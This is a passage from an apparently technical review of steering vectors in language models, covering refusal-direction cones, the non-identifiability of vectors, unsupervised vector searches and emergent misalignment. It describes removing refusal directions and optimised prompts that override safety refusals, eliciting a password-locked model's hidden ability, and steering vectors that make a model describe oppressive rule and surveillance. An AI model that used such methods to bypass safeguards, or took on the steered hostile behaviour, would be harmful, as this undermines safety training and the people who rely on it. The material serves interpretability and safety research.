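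Searches for refusal directions in other models have given more evidence for both versions of the view. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train directions so that adding one causes refusals, and removing it prevents them without changing answers to harmless requests. They then searched for cones, sets of orthogonal directions for which every mixture with positive weights also controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew, although the decline was smaller in larger Qwen models.

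Wollschläger and colleagues gave every added vector the norm of the ordinary contrastive vector, so these directions, unlike the code copies, didn't need extra length. But by the √n rule, a single linear response could account for five orthogonal vectors with the same effect if each were only 2.24 times as long as the shortest vector with that effect. So the results of adding these vectors don't by themselves require more than one mechanism.

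The removals are harder to explain in this way. The squared cosines between any one direction and five orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so if the model's refusal signal lay along a single direction, removing the least aligned of the five would take away at most a fifth of it. Yet in the larger cones, many of the sampled directions still overrode refusals when removed.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that orthogonal directions can interact. Removing one in the early layers changed how strongly the activations lay along another in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that met a stricter condition they call representational independence, in which removing either direction leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still overrode refusals much more often than random ones, but each new one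 tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the contrastive vector. These results are the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism.

They also tested whether text could change activations along one of these directions. An automated search found additions to prompts that reduced the activations' alignment with the first independent direction, and these prompts overrode refusals 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Text can therefore move activations along this direction, unlike x₃, which no text can move. However, the text came from an optimiser, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it processes ordinary requests.

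Other work suggests that different refusal vectors act through mostly the same circuit. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made three refusal vectors for each of two models: a contrastive one, one trained to predict the next token of suitable replies, and one trained on preferences. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers then traced which connections between the model's components carried each vector's effect, and found that about a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of it. These circuits overlapped by about 90% or more across vectors, and one vector's circuit could carry another's effect. A random circuit twice as large recovered less than 10%.

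Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of the vectors' entries to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. The remaining entries overlapped across the three methods far more than chance would predict. A low cosine can therefore exaggerate how different two vectors are. If two vectors share a part that holds 10% of their squared length, and the rest is unrelated and has no effect, their cosine is about 0.1 even though they do the same thing.

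The number of directions also depends on what counts as one behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing too much and too little. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. An SAE analysis showed a set of shared refusal features and others specific to a style or subject.

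Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many dimensions are enough to control refusal, both by adding vectors and by removing directions. For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension was enough in both models they tested, and different methods found different directions that worked about equally well. Even five dimensions didn't reliably control refusals of harmless requests when the models were prompted to refuse everything. A single direction can therefore be enough to control a behaviour without being the only one that works, and a behaviour with the same name may need many.

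### Can behaviour identify a direction?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument, which would apply even to a behaviour with only one mechanism. For a small push v, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian from the source layer to the output. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

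J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

If Jv₀ = 0, the vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output, and so does v plus any other multiple of v₀. The vectors v₀ that satisfy this condition make up the null space of J. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, and no one can tell from the output which of them is the "real" one.

The algebra is correct within the linear approximation and applies to both contrastive and optimised vectors. It means that a vector's effect on the output isn't enough to show that the model represents the concept along exactly that direction. But the experiments provide much weaker support.

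Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random orthogonal vector to contrastive vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They used classifiers to compare the resulting text with text from the original vectors. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. But every modified vector still contained the whole original, so the test shows only that a random addition does little to a trait, as the earlier comparisons with random vectors would suggest. They did not test whether the orthogonal vector could produce the trait alone, as the code copies could.

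The added vectors also do not lie in the null space, where they would leave the output scores unchanged. In a separate test with additions of matched length, adding the orthogonal vector changed Qwen's scores 85% to 105% as much as adding the steering vector did, and Llama's 54% to 84% as much. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these changes were smaller than those from replacing the steering vector with a random one, but a replacement removes one vector and adds another. For formality in Qwen, the steering vector changed the scores by 43.7 and the orthogonal vector changed them by 40.9. Two unrelated changes of those sizes would combine to √(43.7² + 40.9²), or about 60. The replacement changed the scores by 57.8, so the orthogonal vectors behave much like any random ones.

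To estimate the null space's size, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which activations varied noticeably over 200 prompts, and found only about 60 out of 4,096 for Llama. With 200 activations, the count could never have exceeded 200. More importantly, this measures how much activations vary in each direction, whereas the null space consists of directions in which a change has no effect on the output. In the rhyming example, activations never vary along x₃, so this method would count it as having no effect, although it has ten times as much influence on rhyme as x₂. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the same as the null space.

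Another experiment compared each contrastive vector with the direction along which the activations for its prompt pairs varied most. In some cases, the two pointed in quite different directions but gave similar trait scores. For sentiment in Llama, their cosine similarity was −0.54 and their scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on sentiment, and the comparison doesn't include how far each one moved the score from its unsteered value.

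### Fixing the prompts, the layers and the norm

The practical importance of the null-space argument depends on how many null directions there are. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) writes each layer's Jacobian as the identity plus a correction, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. A layer can erase a direction only if its correction cancels that direction exactly, which would be a coincidence. The normalisation before the output discards the length of the final state, so J has at least one exact null direction, but that direction varies with the prompt. The argument therefore depends mostly on directions with a weak effect rather than none.

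There may not be a sharp line between weak and strong directions. Suppose the k-th strongest direction has 1/k of the largest effect. Then 100 directions have at least 1% of the largest effect, and 1,000 have at least 0.1%, so the size of the "null space" depends on the cut-off. A long enough vector along a weak direction can also have a large effect.

Testing several prompts narrows the choice further, because v₀ has to be weak on all of them. If each prompt had 100 strong directions out of 4,096, 41 prompts would leave nothing in the null space if they shared none of these directions, while adding prompts would make no difference if they shared them all. Real models are probably somewhere in between. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in four open models, using different kinds of text. The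 singular values of the average Jacobian, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, could be very unlike those of the individual Jacobians, which could happen only if the Jacobians varied with context. v₀ therefore has to be weak on each prompt and not just on average, since it could raise a score by 3 on one prompt and lower it by 3 on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath's test on different kinds of prompts found differences of up to about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these to noisy classifiers, but the vectors were not equivalent by their own threshold.

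Observing additional layers helps even more. If v₀ has no effect on the output, it must remain in the residual stream until some later layer cancels it, so a researcher who looks at the layer just after the source can usually tell v from v + v₀. Mack and Turner's score uses activations at a later layer instead of the output, so it responds to some differences that the output would hide. But the code copies show that this isn't enough to single out one vector when the pushes are large and the search compares only an average over the tokens of one prompt.

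In the linear case, limiting the norm to the shortest length that gives the desired effect removes the ambiguity. Every other vector with the same effect is the shortest one plus a null-space component at right angles to it, which makes it longer. With w = (1, 1), a limit of 1.41 leaves (1, 1) as the only vector that gives 2, while a limit of 2 also allows (2, 0), (0, 2) and every vector on the line between them. A gradient search can avoid null-space components without a limit, because the gradient contains only directions that affect the score. BiPO starts from zero, so in a linear system it would never pick up a null-space component. A search that starts from a random vector may keep some of the null-space component it started with.

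But the shortest vector isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Limiting the norm makes the answer unique by favouring the directions to which the later layers are most sensitive. In the rhyming example, this selects x₃, although the model uses x₂ for ordinary verse.

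## How often unsupervised vectors give a behaviour that can be named and that lasts

People can often say what a steering vector does without knowing why its direction works. Testing whether unsupervised vectors are interpretable in this weaker sense means counting how many produce a change a reader can name, then checking whether the change also appears on new prompts. Most published counts are small.

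### Four vectors out of 32

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that four of the 32 vectors trained on one request to Qwen-14B-Chat had interesting effects, while most of the rest only reworded the model's refusal. One of the four made the model answer as though the request were about Minecraft, and another as though it were about Dungeons & Dragons. The other two overrode the refusal without an obvious game setting.

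Longer conversations revealed behaviour from these last two vectors that was not apparent from a single reply. One had looked like a vector for real-world answers, but when Mack asked a follow-up question, the model started talking about fantasy settings. With the other, the model tended to treat the conversation as a computer simulation or a mathematical exercise. In both cases, a reminder usually brought the model back to the real world.

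Mack later realised that the experiment had used a non-standard chat format and re-ran part of it with the correct one. Of the first four new vectors, one produced Minecraft answers and one overrode refusals. The original format therefore doesn't seem to have caused the Minecraft behaviour.

### The Minecraft vector

Mack asked the model four more questions while steering it with the Minecraft vector: how to tame a cat, how to tame a wolf, how to mine for diamonds, and whether there was a diamond in the box. Without steering, the answer about the cat recommended patience and treats, and the answer about mining described industrial machinery. With the vector, all four answers were about the game. Even the answer about the box, which began with a disclaimer that the model couldn't see specific boxes, went on to describe where diamonds appear in the game.

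This is good evidence that the behaviour can be named and is at least somewhat general, since none of the four questions mentioned Minecraft. But the game contains cats, wolves and diamonds, so the questions could easily be read as being about it. Mack doesn't report what the vector does when a prompt can't easily be read that way, such as a request for a letter of complaint. The vector could make the model talk about Minecraft whatever the subject, or only make it prefer a Minecraft interpretation when one is possible.

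The Dungeons & Dragons vector passed a similar test. In the steered model's answers, diamond mining was a skill check with a difficulty number, and the box did contain a diamond, worth 10 gold pieces. But when Mack asked how to become invisible, the model listed spells and devices from four games, including Shadowrun and Cyberpunk 2020. "Tabletop role-playing games" would therefore be a more accurate name for the vector.

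The Minecraft answers also contained mistakes. The steered model said to tame a wolf with a bowl of raw fish, which doesn't work in the game. When Mack asked the unsteered model how to tame a wolf in Minecraft, it correctly recommended bones. Mack concludes that the vector disrupts some of the model's knowledge as well as setting the topic. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the unsteered model's question named the game. The unsteered model also wrongly said to get the bones from cows or chickens, when they come mainly from skeletons. Still, the steered model made other odd mistakes, such as telling the user to make raw fish by cooking salmon in a furnace.

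On the feature view, the vector is simply the model's own direction for Minecraft, so adding it should have much the same effect as putting the word "Minecraft" in the prompt. These mistakes suggest that the vector also contains something else, or that it is too long. Repeating the questions with a shorter vector would help to separate these explanations, because the answers should improve if length was the only problem.

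Deep causal transcoding produced a similar vector in the larger Qwen-1.5-32B-Chat. The vector made the model interpret requests as questions about music theory. For example, it explained "identity theft" as playing the melody of one song over the chords of another. The researcher described the example as cherry-picked, so it shows that such vectors exist in a second model but not how common they are.

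### Reasoning step by step

Another of Mack's experiments measured generality as accuracy on new problems. The prompt gave Qwen-1.8B-Base an arithmetic problem, "a=6+2, b=3+7. What is a*b?", followed immediately by the answer, 80. It then gave a second problem of the same form with different numbers and no answer. This layout encouraged the model to answer without showing its working, and it got only 11% of such problems right. Mack trained 32 vectors on one prompt of this kind. Seven of them made the model reason step by step, and one of the seven raised its accuracy to 63% on problems with new numbers.

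The behaviour was somewhat inconsistent. On the training prompt, the steered model first wrote 80, the answer to the other problem, then explained its working at length and reached the correct answer, 99. On a test problem, it wrote the whole calculation in one line.

Luck in choosing the vector can't explain the improvement. If none of the 32 vectors had any effect and the test contained 100 problems, the best of them would score about 17% or 18% by chance, far below 63%. The marking was slightly generous because it accepted the right product in any of three set phrases, even after a wrong first guess. But the model would rarely write the right product without working it out.

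This is the strongest evidence in the 2024 work that an unsupervised vector can produce a useful behaviour on new inputs, but the test problems differed from the training problem only in their numbers. Mack doesn't give the accuracy of the other six vectors, or say whether any of the seven makes the model reason step by step about other subjects.

In a later comment, Mack reports a harder test of the same kind. The model had learned to hide its mathematical ability unless the prompt contained a password. It solved 65% of problems with the password and 3% without it. Mack trained 512 vectors by deep causal transcoding on eight problems, picked the best one using 32 others, and tested it on 100 more. With this vector, the model solved 23% of the test problems without the password, which recovers about a third of the hidden ability. Because the final test used new problems, choosing the best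 of 512 vectors didn't inflate the result. But Mack chose the vector by its accuracy, so this method requires knowing in advance which ability to look for.

### Spliced topics and Portuguese arithmetic

Some vectors produce a change that is easy to describe but hard to name as a single concept. The clearest examples come from the chat model in which Mack had planted the backdoors about cheese and hatred. That model had learned to begin ordinary arithmetic answers with "First, we get the values of a and b." With one vector, it instead began by getting information about two suspects, presented the two sums as facts about the suspects, and then gave clues involving a red shirt and a white hat. Another vector turned "a" into a kind of citrus fruit. A third made the model give the sums in milligrams per cubic metre, and a fourth made it give street directions containing numbers from the problem,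 such as "5th Street" and "9 blocks".

Mack compares these answers to dreams. They all keep the opening "First, we get the" and then continue with an unexpected word. A simpler explanation may be that the vector does little more than change that word, and the model then carries on in the same vein, as it would after any strange opening. To test this, someone could give the unsteered model the opening about the two suspects and let it finish. If it also wrote a detective story with sums in it, the vector would need to account for only a few words, not the whole topic. Mack doesn't say what these vectors do on other prompts, so their effects may not generalise.

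The unsupervised adapters, whose push depends on the text, show how one part of a behaviour can last while another doesn't. Mack trained one on a single arithmetic problem with Qwen-1.8B-Base, and it made the model reply in Portuguese. It had the same effect on the three other problems that Mack shows, but the arithmetic went wrong in different ways:

| Problem | Correct answer | Answer with the adapter | How the model got it |
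|---|---|---|---|
| (8 + 2) × (9 + 1), used in training | 100 | 17 | Added 8 and 9 |
| (1 + 2) × (5 + 3) | 24 | −24 | Multiplied 1 + 5 by 1 − 5 |
| (3 + 3) × (9 + 1) | 60 | 12 | Read the product as 3 + 9, then also wrote 6 × 2 |
| (2 + 8) × (8 + 3) | 110 | 10 | Added 2 and 8 |

Mack calls this a "Portuguese math-reasoning" adapter, but only the "Portuguese" part fits all four answers well. In three of the four, the model also explains multiplication as addition, which may be a second pattern. Mack doesn't give the unadapted model's accuracy on this version of the problem, so it is unclear how much the adapter contributes to the errors. Mack's preliminary impression is that adapters generalise less well than vectors, which would make sense because an adapter has many more parameters to fit to a single prompt.

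### Twenty adapters and their vectors

A more systematic count comes from the search that trains adapters to move the model's output probabilities away from the original. The researcher trained 20 adapters on Qwen1.5-14B, extracted steering vectors from each, and scored how well the vectors reproduced the adapter's behaviour:

1. Run the model with the adapter on 96 new prompts.
2. Give the answers, along with the original model's, to a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six random batches. For each batch, Gemini writes a summary of what has changed, such as "more assertive".
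3. Replace the adapter with its steering vectors and repeat, which gives six more summaries.
4. Convert the summaries to numerical vectors and compute the cosine between each adapter summary and each vector summary.
5. Pair the summaries one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and normalise the total.

The pairing in step 5 is necessary because one adapter can change several things, and different summaries may mention different changes. Suppose the adapter and the vector each have two summaries. The first adapter summary has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two vector summaries, and the second has similarities of 0.85 and 0.4. Pairing the two most similar summaries first gives 0.9 and 0.4, an average of 0.65, while the pairing with the highest average gives 0.8 and 0.85, an average of 0.825.

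The scores ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86, and the researcher treated the top five as good matches. Three were cleanly steerable. One made the model ask follow-up questions, one made it preachy and one made it more empathetic. A fourth made the model more likely to present itself as an AI, but the effect didn't generalise well. The fifth behaved strangely when reversed.

The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. There are 720 ways to pair six summaries with six others, and choosing the best pairing raises the score even if the two sets are unrelated. A useful baseline would compare each adapter with the vectors from a different adapter. If these mismatched pairs also scored about 0.7, because every summary describes a change in the tone of a chat reply, then the lowest of the 20 scores would indicate no match. If they scored 0.3, all 20 would be fairly good matches, and a cutoff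 at five would be arbitrary.

The score also doesn't measure whether a behaviour is easy to name. One adapter made the model brash and rude on almost every prompt, and rudeness is as easy to name as empathy. Its vectors scored 0.80 but failed to make the model rude.

The researcher tested the three steerable vectors further. Increasing the strength of the follow-up-question vector put more question marks in the answers, until at a strength of 7 the model rambled through questions and sometimes left the question marks out. For empathy, Gemini compared unlabelled steered and unsteered answers to 28 prompts, and a similar test covered preachiness. In both tests, the steered answers lost at strengths above about 4, as their quality fell. These tests are better evidence than a few examples, but they checked names the researcher had already given the vectors.

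### A vector with a different meaning in reverse

Gemini described the fifth vector as adding a third character to the conversation. When the researcher subtracted it, the model reliably wrote poetic text full of alliteration, which isn't the opposite of adding a character. The proposed explanation is that the vector mixes two directions:

v ≈ w₁c − w₂a

Here c adds a character, a produces alliteration, and w₂ is much larger than w₁. Adding v suppresses alliteration, but ordinary answers contain so little of it that the reader notices only the extra character. Subtracting v promotes alliteration so strongly that it dominates the text.

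The researcher hasn't tested this explanation. If it is right, the original name described only a small part of the vector. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 5 and the two directions at right angles, the character direction would account for about 4% (1/26) of the vector's squared length. Readers can name only the changes they can see, and suppressing something rare causes almost no visible change. Reversing a vector is therefore an easy way to check its name. Subtracting one of Mack's refusal-overriding vectors made the model refuse harmless requests, which supports that vector's name.

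### A replication on a smaller model

*ARENA4.0 Capstone* trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the same refused request as Mack. It reports that "several" correspond to real features but doesn't give a total. The examples include vectors for Vietnamese, German and Chinese, two that make the model act as a mental-health helpline, and some that weaken refusals. None produced Minecraft answers. The researchers adjusted the strength of each vector after training to bring out its behaviour.

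When steered with the helpline vectors, the model described a crisis line when asked for the nearest airport, and said it was there to listen when asked for a poem about flowers. The replication suggests that Llama's developers trained this behaviour into it deliberately, since the replies named real mental-health organisations and gave telephone numbers. If so, the search brought out a complete behaviour that the model already had, even though mental health had not come up in either the search or the new questions. But because the behaviour appeared in reply to unrelated requests, it doesn't show that the vector matches whatever the model normally uses to recognise that a user is in distress.

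The other vectors had less tidy effects. The German vector made the model answer a question about a dog's legs in a broken mixture of German and English. The vectors that weakened refusals often made the model list unlikely meanings of the request. When a user asked for help cheating on an exam, the steered model also offered help with cheating at computer games and on a diet. The researchers say that these aren't strictly vectors against refusal.

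The replication's diversity measure doesn't solve the problem of counting the vectors that give a nameable, lasting behaviour. The researchers had expected it to keep rising as the output became noisier, but it fell to about 0.1 and stayed there up to an R of 32. It also measures only how much the outputs vary, not whether any of them has a clear meaning.

### How much the counts can support

The three studies with a definite count give similar proportions. The intervals in the table are rough, because they treat the vectors as independent.

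| Experiment | Vectors or adapters | Successes | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mack and Turner, refused request | 32 | 4 interesting | 13% (5–28%) |
| Mack and Turner, arithmetic | 32 | 7 that reason step by step | 22% (11–39%) |
| Adapters with KL divergence | 20 | 3 cleanly steerable | 15% (5–36%) |

"Success" means something different in each row, so these results don't show that about one unsupervised vector in six is interpretable. The numbers also count vectors rather than distinct behaviours. All seven arithmetic vectors produce the same behaviour, and two of the four interesting vectors override refusals. In the deep causal transcoding run, 240 of the 512 vectors were successes, but all 240 produced the same behaviour, overriding refusals.

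The proportion also depends on the prompts. Mack finds that, with ten or more prompts, the newer search is good at finding many vectors for the most "salient" concept in them, such as vectors that override refusals when the prompts are harmful requests. A researcher can therefore raise the proportion by choosing prompts that share an obvious theme, but the search is then less likely to find something unexpected.

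In the 2024 work, the same person trained the vectors, chose R by eye and decided which results were interesting. Trying values of R until the outputs look varied and fluent favours nameable behaviours. This is a sensible way to explore a new method, and Mack presents the work as mainly qualitative, but it makes the proportions hard to compare with those for other kinds of vector.

The most important missing number is how often people would find something interesting in the outputs of random vectors. If they did so for 10% of random vectors, a set of 32 would give four or more successes about 40% of the time, and Mack's count would be unremarkable. If they did so for only 1%, the chance of four or more would be about 3 in 10,000. Neither Mack nor the adapter study measured this rate with judges who didn't know which vectors were random. The individual cases are more convincing than the counts,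 because a random vector seems unlikely to produce Minecraft answers to four different questions.

A better test would mix outputs from unsupervised, random and contrastive vectors. One group of judges would see the outputs for half of the prompts and name the change in behaviour, without knowing where each output came from. A second group, given only that name, would try to pick out the steered answers to the other half. Some of the random vectors should be long enough to disturb the later layers as much as the unsupervised ones do, since otherwise they may score worse only because they disturb those layers less. Mack suggested automating part of this work by having a trusted model write questions that explore the limits of each vector's behaviour.

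Even a perfect result on this test would show only that the behaviour can be named and is general, because the judges see only text. That text could be the same whether a vector follows a feature or uses a pathway in the model that ordinary text never activates.

### Checking names against people

Some work from 2026 measures more carefully whether directions can be named, though for directions that come from other methods. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) have a model answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness, average the activations over each answer, and find the two directions along which these averages vary most, rather than searching for vectors with a large effect. They then steer the model both ways along each direction. A Llama model, given only the two resulting texts, labels the difference with one word, such as "formality".

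Eight people had separately listed the style controls they would like for each of 20 prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched something people had asked for. The labels covered an average of 43.6% of each person's requests, where the most that two directions per prompt could cover was 51.7%. When people saw the steered texts with the labels, they rated the labels mostly or highly accurate 75.6% of the time.

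The 72.8% needs a baseline, because a common label such as "formality" is likely to match somebody's request whatever the direction does. Two other results give a rough one. When Mallavarapu and Gu applied the same procedure to numerical summaries of the texts instead of the model's activations, 38.4% of the labels matched, although the directions mostly reflected things like length and vocabulary. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where formatting dominated the variation, 35.3% matched. So a third or more of the labels may match without the direction representing a style that people care about, though the 72.8% for Qwen is still about twice as high as either result.

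These directions have an advantage over Mack's because they come from differences that arise when the model writes normally. Their high success rate may therefore not carry over to vectors that a search selected for their effect. Mallavarapu and Gu also tested stability differently, by repeating the sampling on the same prompts with nine random seeds. The same styles reappeared 82.5% of the time, but a style direction found on one prompt might do something else on another.

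Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, separate naming from testing more carefully. They trained a small network to compress a model's activations into a summary that predicts its own next value, then grouped these summaries into states. They used one set of maths solutions to find the states, a second for GPT-5.4 to name them, and a third to test the result. On 100 solutions from the third set, the sequences of named states scored an average of 5.74 out of 10 for interpretability. These are states the model passes through, not steering vectors, but researchers could split their prompts the same way when naming vectors.

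### Predicting a behaviour before anyone knows about it

Unsupervised searches would be most useful if they could reveal behaviours that nobody has thought to look for. Emergent misalignment is a natural test case. Researchers found that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. A short note from August 2025 is about whether any existing method could have predicted this.

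The note found no claim that a method relying only on a model's inputs and outputs had discovered emergent misalignment. Researchers have proposed explanations using several methods that draw on the model's internals. One linked the behaviour to SAE features for toxic or sarcastic characters, and another amplified the differences between the model before and after training. A third used steering vectors, but these were trained on the insecure code itself, so they weren't unsupervised. All of these results came after the discovery, when researchers already knew which behaviour to look for. The note therefore proposed trying the methods on datasets whose effects haven't been published. An unsupervised search would pass this test only if someone could name the bad behaviour from the steered outputs before learning what the training had done.

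## Whether vectors trained towards a target pick up the general concept or the narrow example

A vector trained to make a model write one particular text might promote a general concept behind that text, or only the text itself. Testing for emergent misalignment can help distinguish the two. If a vector trained on one piece of harmful code also makes the model hostile in conversations unrelated to code, the vector has learned something more general than how to produce that code.

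### One piece of code and eight unrelated questions

*One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (Jacob Dunefsky, 2025) ran this test with four vectors trained on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct using the satisficing loss. Each vector was trained to promote a different piece of harmful code inside a web server program. The loss set a low target, 75% of the log probability that the model gave the code when explicitly asked for something harmful. In one case that log probability was −23, or about 1 in 10 billion, partly because the model could have written so many other harmful things. Three quarters of −23 is about −17, or 3 in 100 million, so training never pushed the model to write that exact code often.

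The code vectors alone often made the model refuse to answer, so Dunefsky added a second vector trained to make refusals less likely. Dunefsky also tested that second vector by itself as a control.

The test questions were the eight that Betley and colleagues had used when they discovered emergent misalignment. One asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, and another asks which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Dunefsky sampled 150 to 200 answers to each question, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated them from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. Each score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the Llama model gave to each. For example, a probability of 0.6 for a rating of 20 and 0.4 for a rating of 70 gave a score of 40. Dunefsky discarded refusals and answers that scored below 50 for coherence.

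All four code vectors made low alignment scores much more common, and the second vector alone had a far smaller effect. The post shows the scores as plots, but it also counts telling words in the first 100 answers to each question, before any were discarded:

| Question and word | With each of the four code vectors | Second vector alone | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling the world: "surveil" | 2, 27, 18, 10 | 0 | 0 |
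| Making a wish: "power" | 11, 5, 4, 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender roles: "nurturing" | 2, 33, 26, 7 | 26 | 0 |
| Making money quickly: "scam" | 0, 5, 4, 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first two rows support the main result. The third shows why the control was necessary, since the second vector alone produced stereotypes about women as often as most of the combinations did. The last row shows a limit of counting words, because it treats an answer that warns against scams the same as one that recommends them.

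The experiment didn't include a vector trained in the same way on harmless code. Cao, Lou and colleagues ran a control like this for a different kind of vector in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, averaged the difference this made to its activations, and added the average to the original model's activations. On two sets of harmful requests, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0% to 23% and 35%. A vector made from secure code left it at 0%, so training on code isn't enough to produce the effect. But because the requests were harmful, the test may measure weaker refusals more than hostility in ordinary conversation.

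Dunefsky also noticed that less obviously harmful code didn't seem to produce general hostility, and suspected the model couldn't tell the code was harmful. If so, a vector can pick up a general concept from an example only if the model already connects the two. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a related pattern in fine-tuning on synthetic tasks. The better a model had learned a task beforehand, the further misaligned training on that task spread to other subjects.

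### How much the vectors have in common

The four searches did not all find a single direction for misalignment, because their vectors only partly align. Their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272. Two random vectors in this model's 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the four clearly share something. But their training examples all used the same programming language and the same kind of program, which could explain much of the overlap.

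Dunefsky trained a fifth vector to make the model give a short hostile reply to a question about how it would like to pass the time. Its cosines with the code vectors ranged from 0.080 to 0.115, with a median of 0.095. These are well above chance, but low enough to suggest that the code vectors resemble each other more because of the code than because of the hostility. But low cosines don't prove that the vectors work differently, as Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors showed.

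A commenter who had worked on the original emergent misalignment study suggested averaging the four code vectors. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part, and every pair has a cosine of 0.27. Each vector then has a cosine of 0.52 with the shared part, and their average has a cosine of 0.77 with it. If the shared part causes the hostility, the average should still produce it. Dunefsky tried the average and, after skimming some answers, reported that the model was still misaligned. This fits a shared cause, but Dunefsky gave no counts.

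### Weak and strong steering

Dunefsky also varied the strength of one code vector on the question about ruling the world. With weak steering, most answers were harmless. As the strength increased, more answers described oppressive rule, and the answers became less coherent. With strong steering, they turned to hacking and computer code, the subject of the training example. Counts of words related to oppression and to code mostly followed the same progression.

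Dunefsky offers an explanation but calls it extremely speculative. The vector may carry both general malice and specific information about code, with its effect depending on how it combines with the prompt. Weak steering would add only malice to an answer about ruling the world, because the information about code doesn't make sense there. Strong steering would override the prompt, so the information about code would appear in the answer.

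A simpler explanation is that the specific content needs stronger steering to appear, whatever the prompt. Suppose each unit of strength adds 1 to a hostility score and 2 to a hacking score, and that hostility appears in the text once its score reaches 2 and hacking once its score reaches 8. Hostility then appears at a strength of 2 and hacking at 4. Repeating the experiment on prompts that range from programming to small talk could separate the two explanations. If Dunefsky is right, even weak steering should bring out the specific content when the prompt is about code. If the thresholds are fixed, the specific content should appear at the same strength on every prompt. Dunefsky also suggests searching for vectors that have a strong effect in many contexts, which should favour the general part.

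Cao, Lou and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with their averaged vectors. The share of answers that were both coherent and harmful was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37% at 2.5, 13% at 3 and 0% at 5. It fell mostly because the answers became incoherent. At a strength of 3, only 63 of 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At 5, only four were coherent. They describe the strongly steered text as repeated markers and near-empty output, not as a return to the training content, and they don't report how much code appeared at each strength. The evidence for a change from general to specific content therefore comes only from Dunefsky's one vector and one question.

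The steered model included less unnecessary code in its answers than the fine-tuned model, with average scores of 11 and 40 out of 100 respectively on one set of requests. This could mean that averaging keeps the general part of what fine-tuning teaches and loses the narrow part. But the steering applied only to the first three tokens of each answer, while fine-tuning affects every token, which could also explain the difference.

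### Recovering a fact that training never stated

A model could express hostility in many ways, so Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, provide a useful contrast by using concepts with a definite right answer. In one task, they replaced a city's name with a codename such as "City 12345" and trained Gemma 3 12B on the city's distance and direction from other cities. They then asked the model to name the city and answer other questions about it. In another, the codename stood for a numerical function, and the model saw only inputs and outputs, then had to describe the function. In a third, the model learned to pick the riskier of two options, though the training never labelled it as risky, and then had to report its own attitude to risk.

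A single trained vector matched or outperformed a LoRA adapter on these tests, although the city task worked only in a few layers. For the cities and functions, Wang, Engels and colleagues added the vector only at the codename. A vector containing only the training distances couldn't help the model answer other questions about the city, so the vector must have led the model to use information it already had. This is better evidence of a general concept than the hostile answers are.

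Training found the right concept each time but not a consistent direction for it, as the many-directions view predicts. An obvious way to make "abcdef" stand for division by four is to add the average activation for the real function minus the activation for the codename. This vector also worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it, no higher than with the equivalent vectors for other functions. Vectors trained for the same function from different random starting points also had low cosine similarity with each other.

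### Why training finds the general solution

None of these losses rewards generality, so something about the model must make general solutions easier to find. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied this by training a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't produce a model that was misaligned only on medical questions. The model still became misaligned in general when one example in six was bad, and when they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

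They did find a narrow solution by adding a penalty:

L = (loss on bad medical advice) + λ KL(original model, trained model, on other subjects)

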